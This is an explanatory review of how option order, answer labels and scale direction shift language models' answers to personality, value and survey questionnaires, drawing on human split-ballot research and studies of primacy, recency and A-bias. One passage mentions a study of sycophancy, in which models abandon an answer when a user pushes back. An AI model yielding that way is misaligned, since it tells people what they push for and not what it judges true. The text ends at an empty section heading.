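# Option-order, label and scale-direction effects in language model questionnaire answers

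## How language models are given questionnaires, and what surveys of people taught about answer order

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Researchers often give these models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, such as personality inventories, value surveys and sets of political questions. They score the replies much as they would score a person's and publish the result as a description of the model, for instance that it avoids risk or leans liberal. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, review such claims and argue that the profiles come mostly from the questionnaires themselves.

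One reason for such doubts is that a model may answer the same question differently when the answers are listed in reverse order or labelled with different letters or numbers. Survey researchers found a version of this problem in people decades ago, and some of the terms used here come from their work. An *item* is one question or statement in a questionnaire. An *option* is one of the available answers, identified by its content ("Agree"). A *label* is the letter, number or other mark that goes with an option ("D").

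### From item to prompt

A model's prompt is a single stretch of text that has to contain everything a person would get from a form or an interviewer. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from a preamble, the item, and a closing part that listed the options. The preamble introduced the statement and told the model to answer in line with one of 50 short self-descriptions. They varied the text around the items to obtain 1,250 simulated response profiles per model. Meyer and colleagues wanted to measure each model's default behaviour, so they gave it no character to play and kept the wording that human respondents had seen.

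Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth* that when the prompt contains a persona, the same text is both the measuring instrument and part of the respondent, and that nothing separates the words that convey the trait from those that only format the answer.

Take the statement "I worry about things", which Meyer and colleagues use as an example of a personality item. A bare prompt might run:

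> Consider the statement "I worry about things." How far do you agree with it? Reply with the label of one option and nothing else.

The options follow. The table shows the same five in a lettered and a numbered version, with three ways of rearranging them.

| Place in list | Lettered version | Options reversed | Letters changed | Numbered version | Numbers inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. Strongly disagree | E. Strongly agree | P. Strongly disagree | 1. Strongly disagree | 5. Strongly disagree |
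| Second | B. Disagree | D. Agree | Q. Disagree | 2. Disagree | 4. Disagree |
| Third | C. Neither | C. Neither | R. Neither | 3. Neither | 3. Neither |
| Fourth | D. Agree | B. Disagree | S. Agree | 4. Agree | 2. Agree |
| Fifth | E. Strongly agree | A. Strongly disagree | T. Strongly agree | 5. Strongly agree | 1. Strongly agree |

Reversing the options moves "Strongly agree" from the bottom of the list to the top but keeps its letter the same. Changing the letters replaces A–E with P–T but keeps the options in the same order. Inverting the numbers also keeps the order, but high numbers now mean disagreement.

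Experiments do not always separate an option's position from its label. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, asked how important having children is to a fulfilling life. Reversing the options moved "Essential" from first place to last, but the letters still ran from A at the top, so its label also changed from A to C. If a model then picks "Essential" less often, that comparison alone cannot show whether the position or the letter is responsible.

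Published scales also differ in the direction of their numbering. In the prompt used in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), a study of conspiracy beliefs in models, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses European Social Survey items on which 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all". A model that tends to choose low numbers would appear to disagree with the conspiracy items and agree with the European Social Survey items.

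The order of options within an item is separate from the order of items in the questionnaire. Researchers can eliminate the effects of item order by asking each item in a fresh conversation, as Meyer and colleagues did.

### Reading the answer

The simplest way to get a model's answer is to let it write a reply and read the answer from that. Tjuatja and colleagues collected 50 replies per question to get a distribution of answers, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to 1. Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. They restricted open-source models to valid answers, but let proprietary models write a reply and used a text-matching rule to find the answer. Researchers may also ask the model for its reasoning before the number. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares prompts with and without this request,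 and treats each sampled conversation as if it were one respondent.

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can get an answer without having the model generate a reply. Before it produces a token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher can read the probabilities of the option labels. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options this way and took the most likely one as the answer, while Schwager and colleagues kept the whole distribution.

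The choice affects which changes a researcher detects. Suppose the probabilities for options 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20, so the top option is 4 and the mean is 3.65. If a new layout moves 0.10 of probability from option 4 ("Agree") to option 5 ("Strongly agree"), the mean rises to 3.75 but the top option is still 4. A researcher who records only the top option will report no effect.

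Probabilities and written replies can also disagree. An instruction-tuned model (one with further training in following requests) may open with "My answer is", or decline to answer, in which case the probability of "D" as the first token is a poor guide to what it would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities matched these models' text answers poorly and were more sensitive to prompt format. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that text answers were more robust than first-token answers to changes in the questions, except in Mistral. Mistral was the only model tested whose first-token answers matched its text answers, and both were about equally robust.

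Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, measured the difference on a larger scale. They had ten open-weight models predict the answers of individual survey respondents in the United States and Germany, using eight read-out methods. Each question appeared in four layouts, with the options given as full text or with an index such as A, B, C, and in original or reversed order. They measured agreement across layouts with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when the answers always match and 0 when they match no more than chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size), kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the software allowed only valid options in the reply, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. For models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method got above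 0.34.

Those models were imitating particular people, so the figures measure how stable their predictions about voters and poll respondents are, not how stable a model's own profile is. The figures still imply that two studies can report very different sensitivity to layout partly because they extract the model's answer in different ways.

### From answers to a score

A Likert scale, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is an ordered set of responses from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On the usual five-point form, "Strongly disagree" counts as 1 and "Strongly agree" as 5. The score for a trait is the sum or average over all the items that measure it.

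Some of those items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreeing raises the score, and others are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing lowers it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used, from a 300-item inventory called the IPIP-NEO-300, has 33 forward-keyed items and 27 reverse-keyed ones. Before averaging, the researcher recodes each reverse-keyed answer *x* as 6 − *x* on a 1-to-5 scale, or as the lowest value plus the highest, minus *x*, on any other scale.

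Someone who answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" has been consistent. The second answer is reverse-scored as 6 − 2 = 4, so the average is 4. Someone who answers 4 to both gets 4 and 2, which average to 3, the middle of the scale. Acquiescence, survey researchers' term for the habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content, therefore tends to cancel out of the score when a questionnaire has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but not when all the items are forward-keyed.

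Reverse keying depends on what the statement means, whereas reversing the options or the numbers changes how the answers appear on the page. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve the same subtraction. In the inverted version of the example, the reply "2" means "Agree", so the researcher has to convert it back to a 4 before applying the keying. Without this step, every answer flips around the midpoint, and an anxious profile is scored as calm. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models that imitate demographic groups, deals with this by mapping the original and flipped scales onto a common range from 0 to 1 before comparing their means.

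### Response order in surveys of people

The standard tool for studying order effects in people is the split ballot. The researcher divides the sample at random, gives each part a different version of the question, and compares the answers. Since chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference larger than sampling error must come from the version. The design avoids asking anyone the same question twice, which would invite people to remember and repeat themselves. (A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the earlier version, so an experimenter can give both versions to the same model.)

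The classic study is Krosnick and Alwin's *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987). In the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, interviewers handed respondents a card listing 13 qualities of children and asked them to choose the three most desirable. About two-thirds saw the standard order and one-third the reverse. Honesty was chosen by 65.7% of respondents when it was third on the standard card, and by 48.4% when it was eleventh on the reversed card. Good manners dropped from 26.4% when listed first to 10.1% when listed last, and fell from fifth to eleventh in the popularity ranking. Being considerate gained 14.6 points when it moved from eleventh on the standard card to third on the reversed one. Qualities in the middle of the list kept nearly the same position and popularity. An advantage for options near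 the top, as found here, is called a primacy effect, and an advantage for options near the end is called a recency effect.

Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge in a footnote that the split was not quite random, since people who got the standard order were better educated. Given how education is related to answers on these items, they argue, the imbalance probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. The order effect also nearly vanished when respondents then named the three *least* important qualities, by which point they knew the list and had three fewer qualities to consider. The underlying contrast between valuing self-direction in children and valuing conformity had the same structure under both orders, though its correlation with income looked stronger under the reversed one. An order effect can thus greatly change how often people choose particular answers while leaving the broader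 pattern mostly unchanged.

Their explanation draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing: people often settle for an acceptable solution to avoid the effort of searching for the best one. A respondent reading down a card may choose the first qualities that seem good enough. Respondents also judge later options against early ones, and think less about the later options because their minds are already full. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the theory predicts recency, a preference for the last options. Respondents have little time to think about the first option before they hear the second, but they can consider the last during the pause that follows, while it is still fresh in memory.

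Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analyzed 548 split-ballot experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Recency was statistically significant in 19.2% of them and primacy in 1.8%. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points by coming last, a modest effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero in most questions. Opposite shifts can offset each other in that average, and the gain varied with education, from 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school to 0.57 among those with at least some college. Effects were larger for harder questions and for options phrased as whole sentences, as the theory predicts.

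Studies have not always found primacy when people read the options and recency when they hear them. Krosnick and Alwin note that many earlier experiments had found no order effect. *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) described many apparently inconsistent findings and said that nobody had properly specified when to expect which effect. Of the two experiments above, one offered 13 qualities to choose among and the other offered two options with no natural order. Neither used an agree/disagree scale, so their percentages don't predict the size of order effects on five-point personality items, even in people.

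### Why the human explanations may not carry over

The explanations for answer-order effects in people don't directly apply to language models. A model receives the whole list as text before it answers, as a person with a card does, and this similarity would suggest primacy. But the explanation for people with cards relies on effort, fatigue and a crowded mind, and a model processes the entire prompt even if an early option is acceptable. The explanation for telephone respondents relies partly on how long interviewers pause, which Holbrook and colleagues timed at around a third of a second, and no interviewer reads to a model.

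Language models have some asymmetries that people don't. In the usual design, the computation at each token uses only the tokens before it, so the model encodes the last option in the context of all the others and the first option in the context of none. This could plausibly favor options at either end of the list. Labels can also affect a model's answer directly. A telephone respondent can answer "unemployment" or "crime" without saying a letter, but a model often replies with just the label, and it may produce some letters more readily than others regardless of which options they stand for.

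The available comparisons give little reason to assume that models and people share a mechanism. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, now long superseded, on response order and four other known survey biases. None matched the human pattern on all five, and all of them shifted their answers in response to misspellings that don't change people's answers. People also tend to be harder to sway when they are sure of their opinion, but in seven of the nine models the size of the shift was unrelated to how uncertain the original answers were.

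More recently, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reported that flipping the response scale moved its models' average answers by about 0.20 on a common 0-to-1 range, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. The direction suggested that the models preferred later options, whereas the satisficing account predicts that people reading a printed list will favour earlier ones. A shift in a mean can't be compared directly with a shift in the percentage choosing an option, but 0.8 of a point seems more than modest.

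## Position effects: favouring the first or the last option

A position effect is the change in how often a model chooses an option when only the option's place in the list changes, while its wording and label stay the same. Flipping a whole answer scale, as in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, changes several things at once. It moves every option except a middle one and reverses which options stand above and below each one. Depending on how the researcher writes the prompt, the letters or numbers may move as well.

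### How to measure a position effect

For an option *o* with the label *l*, the effect of moving it from place *j* to place *k* is

> P(model chooses *o* | place *k*, label *l*) − P(model chooses *o* | place *j*, label *l*)

Suppose a model answers "E. Strongly agree" in 30% of conversations when that option is last in a list of five, and in 42% when it is first but still labelled E. Moving the option from last to first raised its share by 12 percentage points, which is a primacy effect. If the two percentages were swapped, the difference would be −12 points, which is a recency effect.

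The formula compares the same option in different positions because some options are more popular than others. If the last option is "strongly agree", a model that picks it 60% of the time may strongly agree with the statement. Only asking again with the options in a different order can show whether position affected the choice.

Moving one option displaces another, so researchers must choose how to rearrange the rest of the list. Most reverse it, since that takes only two prompts per item. But reversing a list with an odd number of options leaves the middle one in place, and researchers can't tell from two arrangements whether a model prefers, say, second place to fourth for reasons unrelated to the ends of the list.

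With two options, a researcher can measure the position effect by showing every pair in both orders and counting how often the model picks the first-listed option. A model without a position effect does so half the time. If the model picks option X with probability *a* when X is first and *b* when X is second, it picks the first-listed option in a share *S* = (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 of cases, so the position effect *a* − *b* equals 2*S* − 1. A first-option share of 60% therefore means that the model picks an option 20 percentage points more often, on average, when it is listed first than when it is listed second. Comparing a study that reports the share with one that reports the difference requires this conversion.

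### Recency on World Values Survey items

The largest test on actual survey items comes from Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They gave nine models 62 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs and values in many countries. The items covered ten themes, including trust in people and confidence in institutions, and had between 3 and 10 scale points. The models ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all nine are now well behind the best current models.

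The study gave each of the 9 models each of the 62 items 25 times in each of 12 conditions, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The conditions were the original item and 11 altered versions, with changes such as typos, paraphrases, a missing "Don't know" option or a reversed list. The models were instructed to pick one option and reply only with its label. Comparing the original and reversed lists uses two of the conditions, or 27,900 interviews.

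Rupprecht and colleagues had expected primacy, but all nine models chose the first option in the original list more often when the list was reversed and that option came last. The smallest increase was 5% and the median was 82%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the option about 21 times as often, an increase of 2,027%.

Those percentages are ratios of counts, so they are a poor measure of how many answers changed. A model that rarely chose the first option initially can show a very large percentage increase after a moderate shift. Each model gave 1,550 answers per condition. An increase from 10 choices to 213 would be about 2,027%, and so would an increase from 35 to 744, but the first is a shift of 13 percentage points and the second a shift of 46.

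To see how many items were affected, the researchers also checked whether each item's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after the change. When they reversed the options, the distribution stayed the same for 69% of items with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 68% with Mistral-7B, 50% with Llama-3.3-70B and none with Llama-3.2-1B. In the steadier models, the lean toward the end of the list therefore came from a minority of items. It also depended on wording. When the researchers both paraphrased the question and reversed the list, Gemini's share of unchanged items fell to 24%.

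### What else the reversal changed

It is harder to say how much of this is a position effect as defined above, because Rupprecht and colleagues describe the reversal in two ways that don't match. In their example, which asks how important family is in the respondent's life, each number moves with its option. In their written description, the numbers stay in place while the options move, so 1 changes from meaning "Very important" to meaning "Not important". The table shows both versions for the family item.

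| Place in list | Original | Reversed, as in the worked example | Reversed, as in the written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 = Very important | −1 = Don't know | 1 = Not important at all |
| Second | 2 = Rather important | 4 = Not important at all | 2 = Not very important |
| Third | 3 = Not very important | 3 = Not very important | 3 = Rather important |
| Fourth | 4 = Not important at all | 2 = Rather important | 4 = Very important |
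| Fifth | −1 = Don't know | 1 = Very important | Don't know (place not stated) |

If the models saw the worked example, "Very important" kept its number and only its place changed, as the definition requires. If they saw the version in the written description, "Very important" moved from first place to last and its number also changed from 1 to 4. A model that favours higher numbers would then produce the same result as one that favours the end of the list. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to models, defines reversal in nearly the same words as the written description, with the numbers staying in place. This shows that the second version is used in practice, but not which version these nine models saw.

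In the worked example, "Don't know" moves from the bottom of the list to the top, and some models then used it much less. The combined share of "Don't know" and invalid replies fell from 18.8% to 1.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.0% to 8.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. This left about 265 and 494 more interviews, respectively, for the other options, including "Very important". The drop may itself be a recency effect, since "Don't know" was no longer last. But some of the gain for "Very important" could then come from fewer refusals rather than from changes between substantive answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B gave no refusals or invalid replies in either condition and still showed the increase.

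The wording of the question also stayed the same when the answer list was reversed. In the family example, the question lists the answers from "very important" to "not important at all", so "very important" came first in the question but last in the reversed list. A cleaner test would reverse the order in both places or leave the answers out of the question.

The nine models chose the same answer more often after the reversal put it last, and in most of them the increase was too large to dismiss, but position in the list may not be the only cause. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* provides some support for a position effect. It found a lean toward later options in every demographic subgroup, whether the model received a persona in the prompt or had extra training to imitate the group, and it attributes the lean to the underlying model that both methods share. This is a second case of recency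 on survey items, though the subgroups shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

### An earlier study with an ambiguous sign

Rupprecht and colleagues extended the work of Tjuatja and colleagues, who reversed the options in 271 questions from Pew Research Center polls. Every option that moved also changed its letter. The models' answers mostly didn't shift the way people's do, and larger models were not consistently more or less affected. The chat versions of Llama 2, which were trained on human feedback, tended to react less than the base versions to the changes that bias people.

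The study is good early evidence that reordering options changes answers, but poor evidence of whether models favour the first or the last option, because the sign of its order effect is unclear. It takes the count for the original list's first option when that option comes last in the reversed list, and subtracts the option's count in the original list. A positive number therefore means recency. Yet the study describes primacy as the human pattern in written surveys and treats positive numbers as human-like, so either the formula or the interpretation must be the wrong way round.

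### Primacy in similarity judgements

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found the opposite with a design that does separate place from label. They showed GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They independently swapped the order of those two sets and the order of their labels. They also varied whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether the model had to justify its answer. These five two-way variations gave 32 versions of each of 180 comparisons, or 5,760 prompts, of which GPT-4 completed 5,447.

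GPT-4 chose the first of the two options in 63.21% of cases, Llama 3.1 in 58.14% and GPT-3 in 53.16%. By the conversion above, a set did about 26, 16 and 6 points better, respectively, in first place than in second. Columbia Business School's press release about the research, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), adds a simpler replication with 64,800 trials, in which the first option's share was 64.29%.

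The headline of that press release is too strong, because the size of GPT-4's preference depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. GPT-4 chose the first option only 53.55% of the time when the options were labelled with the letters that most questionnaires use, but 73.35% of the time when they were labelled with the symbols #, % and *. Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 relies more on order when the labels are less informative. Asking GPT-4 for a justification reduced the first-option share from 67.87% to 58.28%, but the same request strengthened GPT-3's preference for the first option.

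The study's most quoted figure is that GPT-4 gave the same answer in 91.67% of cases under one version of the prompt. In that version, the first option was also labelled B, and GPT-4 preferred B to C regardless of order. The figure therefore combines a position effect with a label effect and shouldn't be used as a measure of either alone.

GPT-4 favoured the first option both when asked which set was closer to the reference set (70.36% of cases) and when asked which was farther (56.37%). The task itself could explain some of this preference, because the reference set comes at the top of the prompt, nearer to the first option, and a model could confuse nearness on the page with similarity. If that were the only cause, however, GPT-4 should have leaned toward the second option when asked which set was farther. Most of the preference is not peculiar to the task. The two rates average about 63%,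 so roughly 13 points of the excess over 50% are common to both questions and about 7 depend on which question was asked.

Another possible explanation is that people tend to list more important or more likely things first, and that models have learned to treat order as a clue. Brucks and Toubia tested this by telling the models that they had randomized the order and the labels. A respondent using order as a clue should then ignore it, but neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3.1 became less biased. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model might have learned the association without being able to set it aside on request.

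### Both directions in one model

The studies so far differ in their models and their tasks, so either could explain the conflict. A more recent study, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), found that a single model could favour the first option or the last, though it mainly examines whether models abandon an answer when a user pushes back. Eleven models judged whether the narrator of a short moral story had acted wrongly or acceptably, then answered again in one of three formats. In open restatement, the model replied freely and ended with a fixed verdict line. In the yes/no format, it answered either whether the action was wrong or whether it was acceptable. In forced choice, it picked between two lettered verdicts. Each format came in both orders, so the researchers could check the effect of order.

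The model gpt-5-mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points in open restatement, but favoured the last by 23.3 points in the yes/no format and by 12.9 points in forced choice. The stories were the same throughout, so changing how the answer was requested was enough to turn primacy into recency.

The other models mostly showed no clear order effects. Of 90 checks on option order within the final question, 20 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and most of those were for gpt-5-mini. The researchers checked two order effects in gpt-6-astra, the newest model, and both were zero. When the models first judged the stories, before any pushback, they slightly favoured the first option, by 2.1 points on average. In 82.7% of model-and-story pairs, the model gave the same verdict in all 33 draws across both orders.

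Unusually, the model's own earlier answer was in the conversation when it answered again. Having an answer to repeat may well suppress order effects, so answers that were stable here may be less stable on a new questionnaire item. The reversal in gpt-5-mini is harder to explain this way, because the earlier answer was present in all three formats.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on yes/no questions about moral dilemmas, with "yes" printed first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. Comparing results for the same word in both positions gives a position effect as the formula defines it. Both Gemini models favoured the first-printed answer. The Claude models with sizeable effects favoured the last, by up to 33 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, although some of the data behind that estimate were missing.

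This apparent difference between companies depends on the answer labels. When Huang repeated the experiment with neutral labels such as A and B in place of "yes" and "no", some models favoured the opposite position. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, position was the only bias that the analysis detected, and its direction reversed when the labels changed. Huang concludes that the direction depends on the particular form of the question rather than on the provider.

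### Weighing the explanations for the conflict

The evidence is strongest for answer format, because Huang and Zhang changed the format while keeping the model and the stories the same. Format could plausibly explain much of the disagreement between the two large studies. Rupprecht and colleagues asked for only a label from an ordered scale, while Brucks and Toubia asked for a comparison between two unordered sets, half of the time with an explanation. But neither study used the other's format, so nobody has shown that format explains the disagreement.

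The favoured position can also depend on the number of options, at least in some models. *SCOPE* (2025) recorded which positions models favoured on multiple-choice questions with four and five options. With four, the ChatGPT models, the Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first option most often. With five, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to favouring the fourth or the last, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models still favoured the first. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a marked preference for the third of four options, which a study comparing only the first and last options would miss.

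A long list doesn't by itself make models favour the last options. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten options, each tied to a cultural cluster such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia, and every cluster appeared about equally often in each position. Without a position effect, each position would account for 10% of the times that models chose a given cluster. The first position accounted for 15.6% for Confucian Asia and 15.5% for Eastern Europe, and it was over-represented for nine of the ten clusters. *CCD-Bench* classes the effect as negligible because Cramér's V, a general measure of association, stayed below 0.10. That is reasonable for a study that balanced its lists, but it is a real problem for a researcher who uses a single order if an option gets about 50% more choices for being first. The figures also pool all 17 models, so opposite position effects in different models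 may have partly cancelled out.

When each label stays with the same position, a model's preference for a label can look like a preference for a position. If the letters always run from A at the top, a model that tends to choose A will seem to favour the first option. If the numbers rise down the page, a model that tends to choose high numbers will seem to favour the last. A preference for the letter A can't explain the result in Brucks and Toubia, who varied the labels independently of position. A preference for high numbers might explain part of the result in Rupprecht and colleagues, if the models were given the version in the paper's written description.

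Models differ in which position they favour, but a model's family may not predict the direction. A Llama 3.1 model favoured the first option in Brucks and Toubia's comparisons, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model showed the most extreme recency of the nine models tested on the World Values Survey items. The two Llama models may differ in size, so the comparison is imperfect.

### What can be said about direction

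The evidence fits better with option bias having no general direction than with one end being favoured overall. Models can favour the first option, the last option or one in between, and the same model can switch ends when the answer format or the labels change. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of option bias as well established and its direction as disputed. It is right about the direction, though "disputed" suggests that one side will turn out to be correct.

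I don't think the size of the position effect is well established either. It was zero for gpt-6-astra and 33 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even within GPT-4, it was about 7 points with letter labels and about 47 with symbols.

The direction of the effect may depend loosely on whether the options are ordered. Both studies of ordered survey scales found recency, while studies in which models chose among unordered alternatives more often found primacy. Personality and value questionnaires mostly use ordered scales, so recency is the better guess for them. It is only a guess, because the survey evidence comes from older models and from reversals that may have changed more than the order, and because gpt-5-mini and some Claude models favoured the last of two options on moral questions that had no scale. A researcher who wants to know which position a model favours on a particular questionnaire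 has to reorder the options in that questionnaire, using the format that will produce the published score. A correction borrowed from another test may have the wrong sign, which would make the error larger.

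## Label effects: favouring particular letters or numbers

A label effect is the change in how often a model chooses an option when its letter, number or other mark changes but its wording and place in the list stay the same. Ordinary questionnaires can't separate this effect from the effect of position, because the first option is always labelled A.

*PageRecall* (2026) tests a system for answering questions from research literature. The system answered D to 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions, although the correct answers seemed to be spread fairly evenly over the four letters. D was always the last option, so it is unclear from the counts whether the system favoured the letter or the last position.

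Moving the options around under fixed letters can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because each letter stays in the same place. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answer under each of the letters A to D in turn and found that some models avoided D, but it acknowledges that this method can't separate the two biases. The letters also stay in alphabetical order in the multiple-choice test of *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), so the position bias measured there is the joint effect of letter and position.

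### Separating the letter from the place

To separate label effects from order effects, a researcher has to vary the letters independently of the order, even though some of the resulting lists look odd. With two options, this takes four prompts. The table shows invented results for one model and one item.

| List as the model sees it | Place of "Agree" | Letter of "Agree" | Model chooses "Agree" |
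|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agree, B. Disagree | First | A | 70% |
| B. Agree, A. Disagree | First | B | 50% |
| B. Disagree, A. Agree | Second | A | 66% |
| A. Disagree, B. Agree | Second | B | 46% |

Changing the letter of "Agree" from B to A adds 20 points whether "Agree" is listed first (70 − 50) or second (66 − 46), so the label effect is 20 points. Moving "Agree" from second place to first adds 4 points under either letter, so the position effect is 4 points. A researcher who only reversed the options, keeping the letters in the usual order, would compare 70% with 46% and report a primacy effect of 24 points, 20 of which come from the letter.

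The two effects can also cancel. Suppose the model still favours A by 20 points but favours the last option, rather than the first, by 20 points. The four percentages, in the order of the table, might be 58, 38, 78 and 58. An ordinary reversal, which compares the top row with the bottom row, shows no difference, even though the model's agreement ranges from 38% to 78% depending on the layout.

Five options can be arranged in 120 orders and assigned letters in 120 ways, which gives 14,400 combinations. Researchers can sample from these at random, or they can rotate the order and the letters independently. Rotation takes 25 prompts and gives every option each combination of place and letter once.

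### A-bias in answers to census questions

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) is the best-known test of label effects on survey questions. The researchers gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, about personal facts such as sex, health insurance, education, employment and income. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and several generations of Llama, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took each model's answers from the probabilities of the label tokens, rescaled to add up to 1.

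They first asked the questions in the survey's own order and measured how evenly each model spread its answers, using normalized entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it gives every option the same probability. Among people, entropy varies greatly by question. Answers about sex split almost evenly, whereas most people answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. Among base models, which have no instruction tuning, entropy hardly varied by question but rose steadily with model size. This suggested that the answers depended more on the model than on the question.

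The researchers then measured a quantity that they call A-bias. For a question with *k* options,

> A-bias = P(model chooses the option labelled "A", averaged over random orders of the options) − 1/*k*

Each option is labelled A equally often, so a model that ignores layout chooses A in 1/*k* of cases and has an A-bias of zero. A model that always answers A scores 0.5 on a two-option question and 0.8 on a five-option question. A negative score means the model avoids A. With two options, the A-bias is half the difference that an ordinary reversal produces. The model in the table chooses A 62% of the time in the two alphabetical lists, so its A-bias is 0.12, or 12 percentage points, which is half its 24-point reversal difference.

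All 43 models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which often answered A almost regardless of the question. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models. But the letters were always in alphabetical order in this measurement, so A always came first and the measured bias combines a label effect with a position effect.

In an appendix, the researchers separated label bias from position bias in five families of models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA. They randomized the order of the options and the assignment of the letters independently, and collected 3,000 response distributions for each model and question. Both biases were statistically significant on most questions, but label bias was more common. The preference for A also tended to be stronger than the preference for the first option, especially in small models.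 Both biases declined as models grew, though the decline was clearer for position bias. With 3,000 distributions per question, even a small bias is statistically significant, so the number of significant questions shows how widespread a bias was but not how large.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour the label "A" because it is also an English word that often begins a sentence. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often. Small models then favoured "I" over "A", which fits the explanation.

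The other experiment used letters with similar frequencies in English, beginning with R, S and N. The share of questions with significant label bias fell somewhat, but position bias became considerably stronger in models of every size. Brucks and Toubia saw the same in GPT-4 when symbols replaced letters. Replacing A and B with less familiar labels may therefore reduce label bias but increase position bias.

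### What was left after averaging

To remove the biases, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. They used every order where they could, but at most 5,000 for questions with more than six options and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query.

After averaging, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, and entropy no longer increased with model size. Larger models had seemed to give more varied answers because they were less fixed on a single label. Without averaging, GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on the order of the two answers to the question about sex.

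A model can favour one label every time and still have a uniform average. For example, it might put 70% of its probability on A whatever A stands for. With two options, each one is A in half of the orders and B in the other half, so each averages (70 + 30)/2 = 50%. Any model that ignores the content of the options will look balanced after averaging. The base models' uniform averages therefore mean that content had little influence on their answers, which is a more damaging finding than neutrality would be.

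The averaged answers of instruction-tuned models varied much more from question to question, so the questions' content did affect them. But these answers were still more evenly spread than those of the US population, and mostly closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. Even GPT-4, whose answers were closest to people's, was nearer to the census than to the uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

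Under the ordinary prompt, the models differed in how closely their answers matched those of the US population and of each state. Averaging also largely removed these differences, but every model still appeared closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

That pattern offers a simple explanation for some earlier claims. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with lower-income, politically moderate and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, within the categories of income, ideology and religion, these groups' poll answers were spread most evenly across the options. A model that picked options uniformly at random would therefore have matched them best.

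The researchers repeated the analysis on about 1,500 questions from Pew's American polls and about 2,300 from international surveys of attitudes and values, with very similar results for the models that they could run themselves. This partly answers the objection that a language model has no sex, income or health insurance, so a uniform answer to a census question is reasonable and is little evidence of how the model answers opinion questions. A larger limitation is that the researchers read answers from first-token probabilities, which Ahnert and colleagues found to be far less stable across layouts than written replies in larger models. Some of the A-bias may therefore come from this method and be absent from the answers the models would have written.

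### Shuffling and removing the letters

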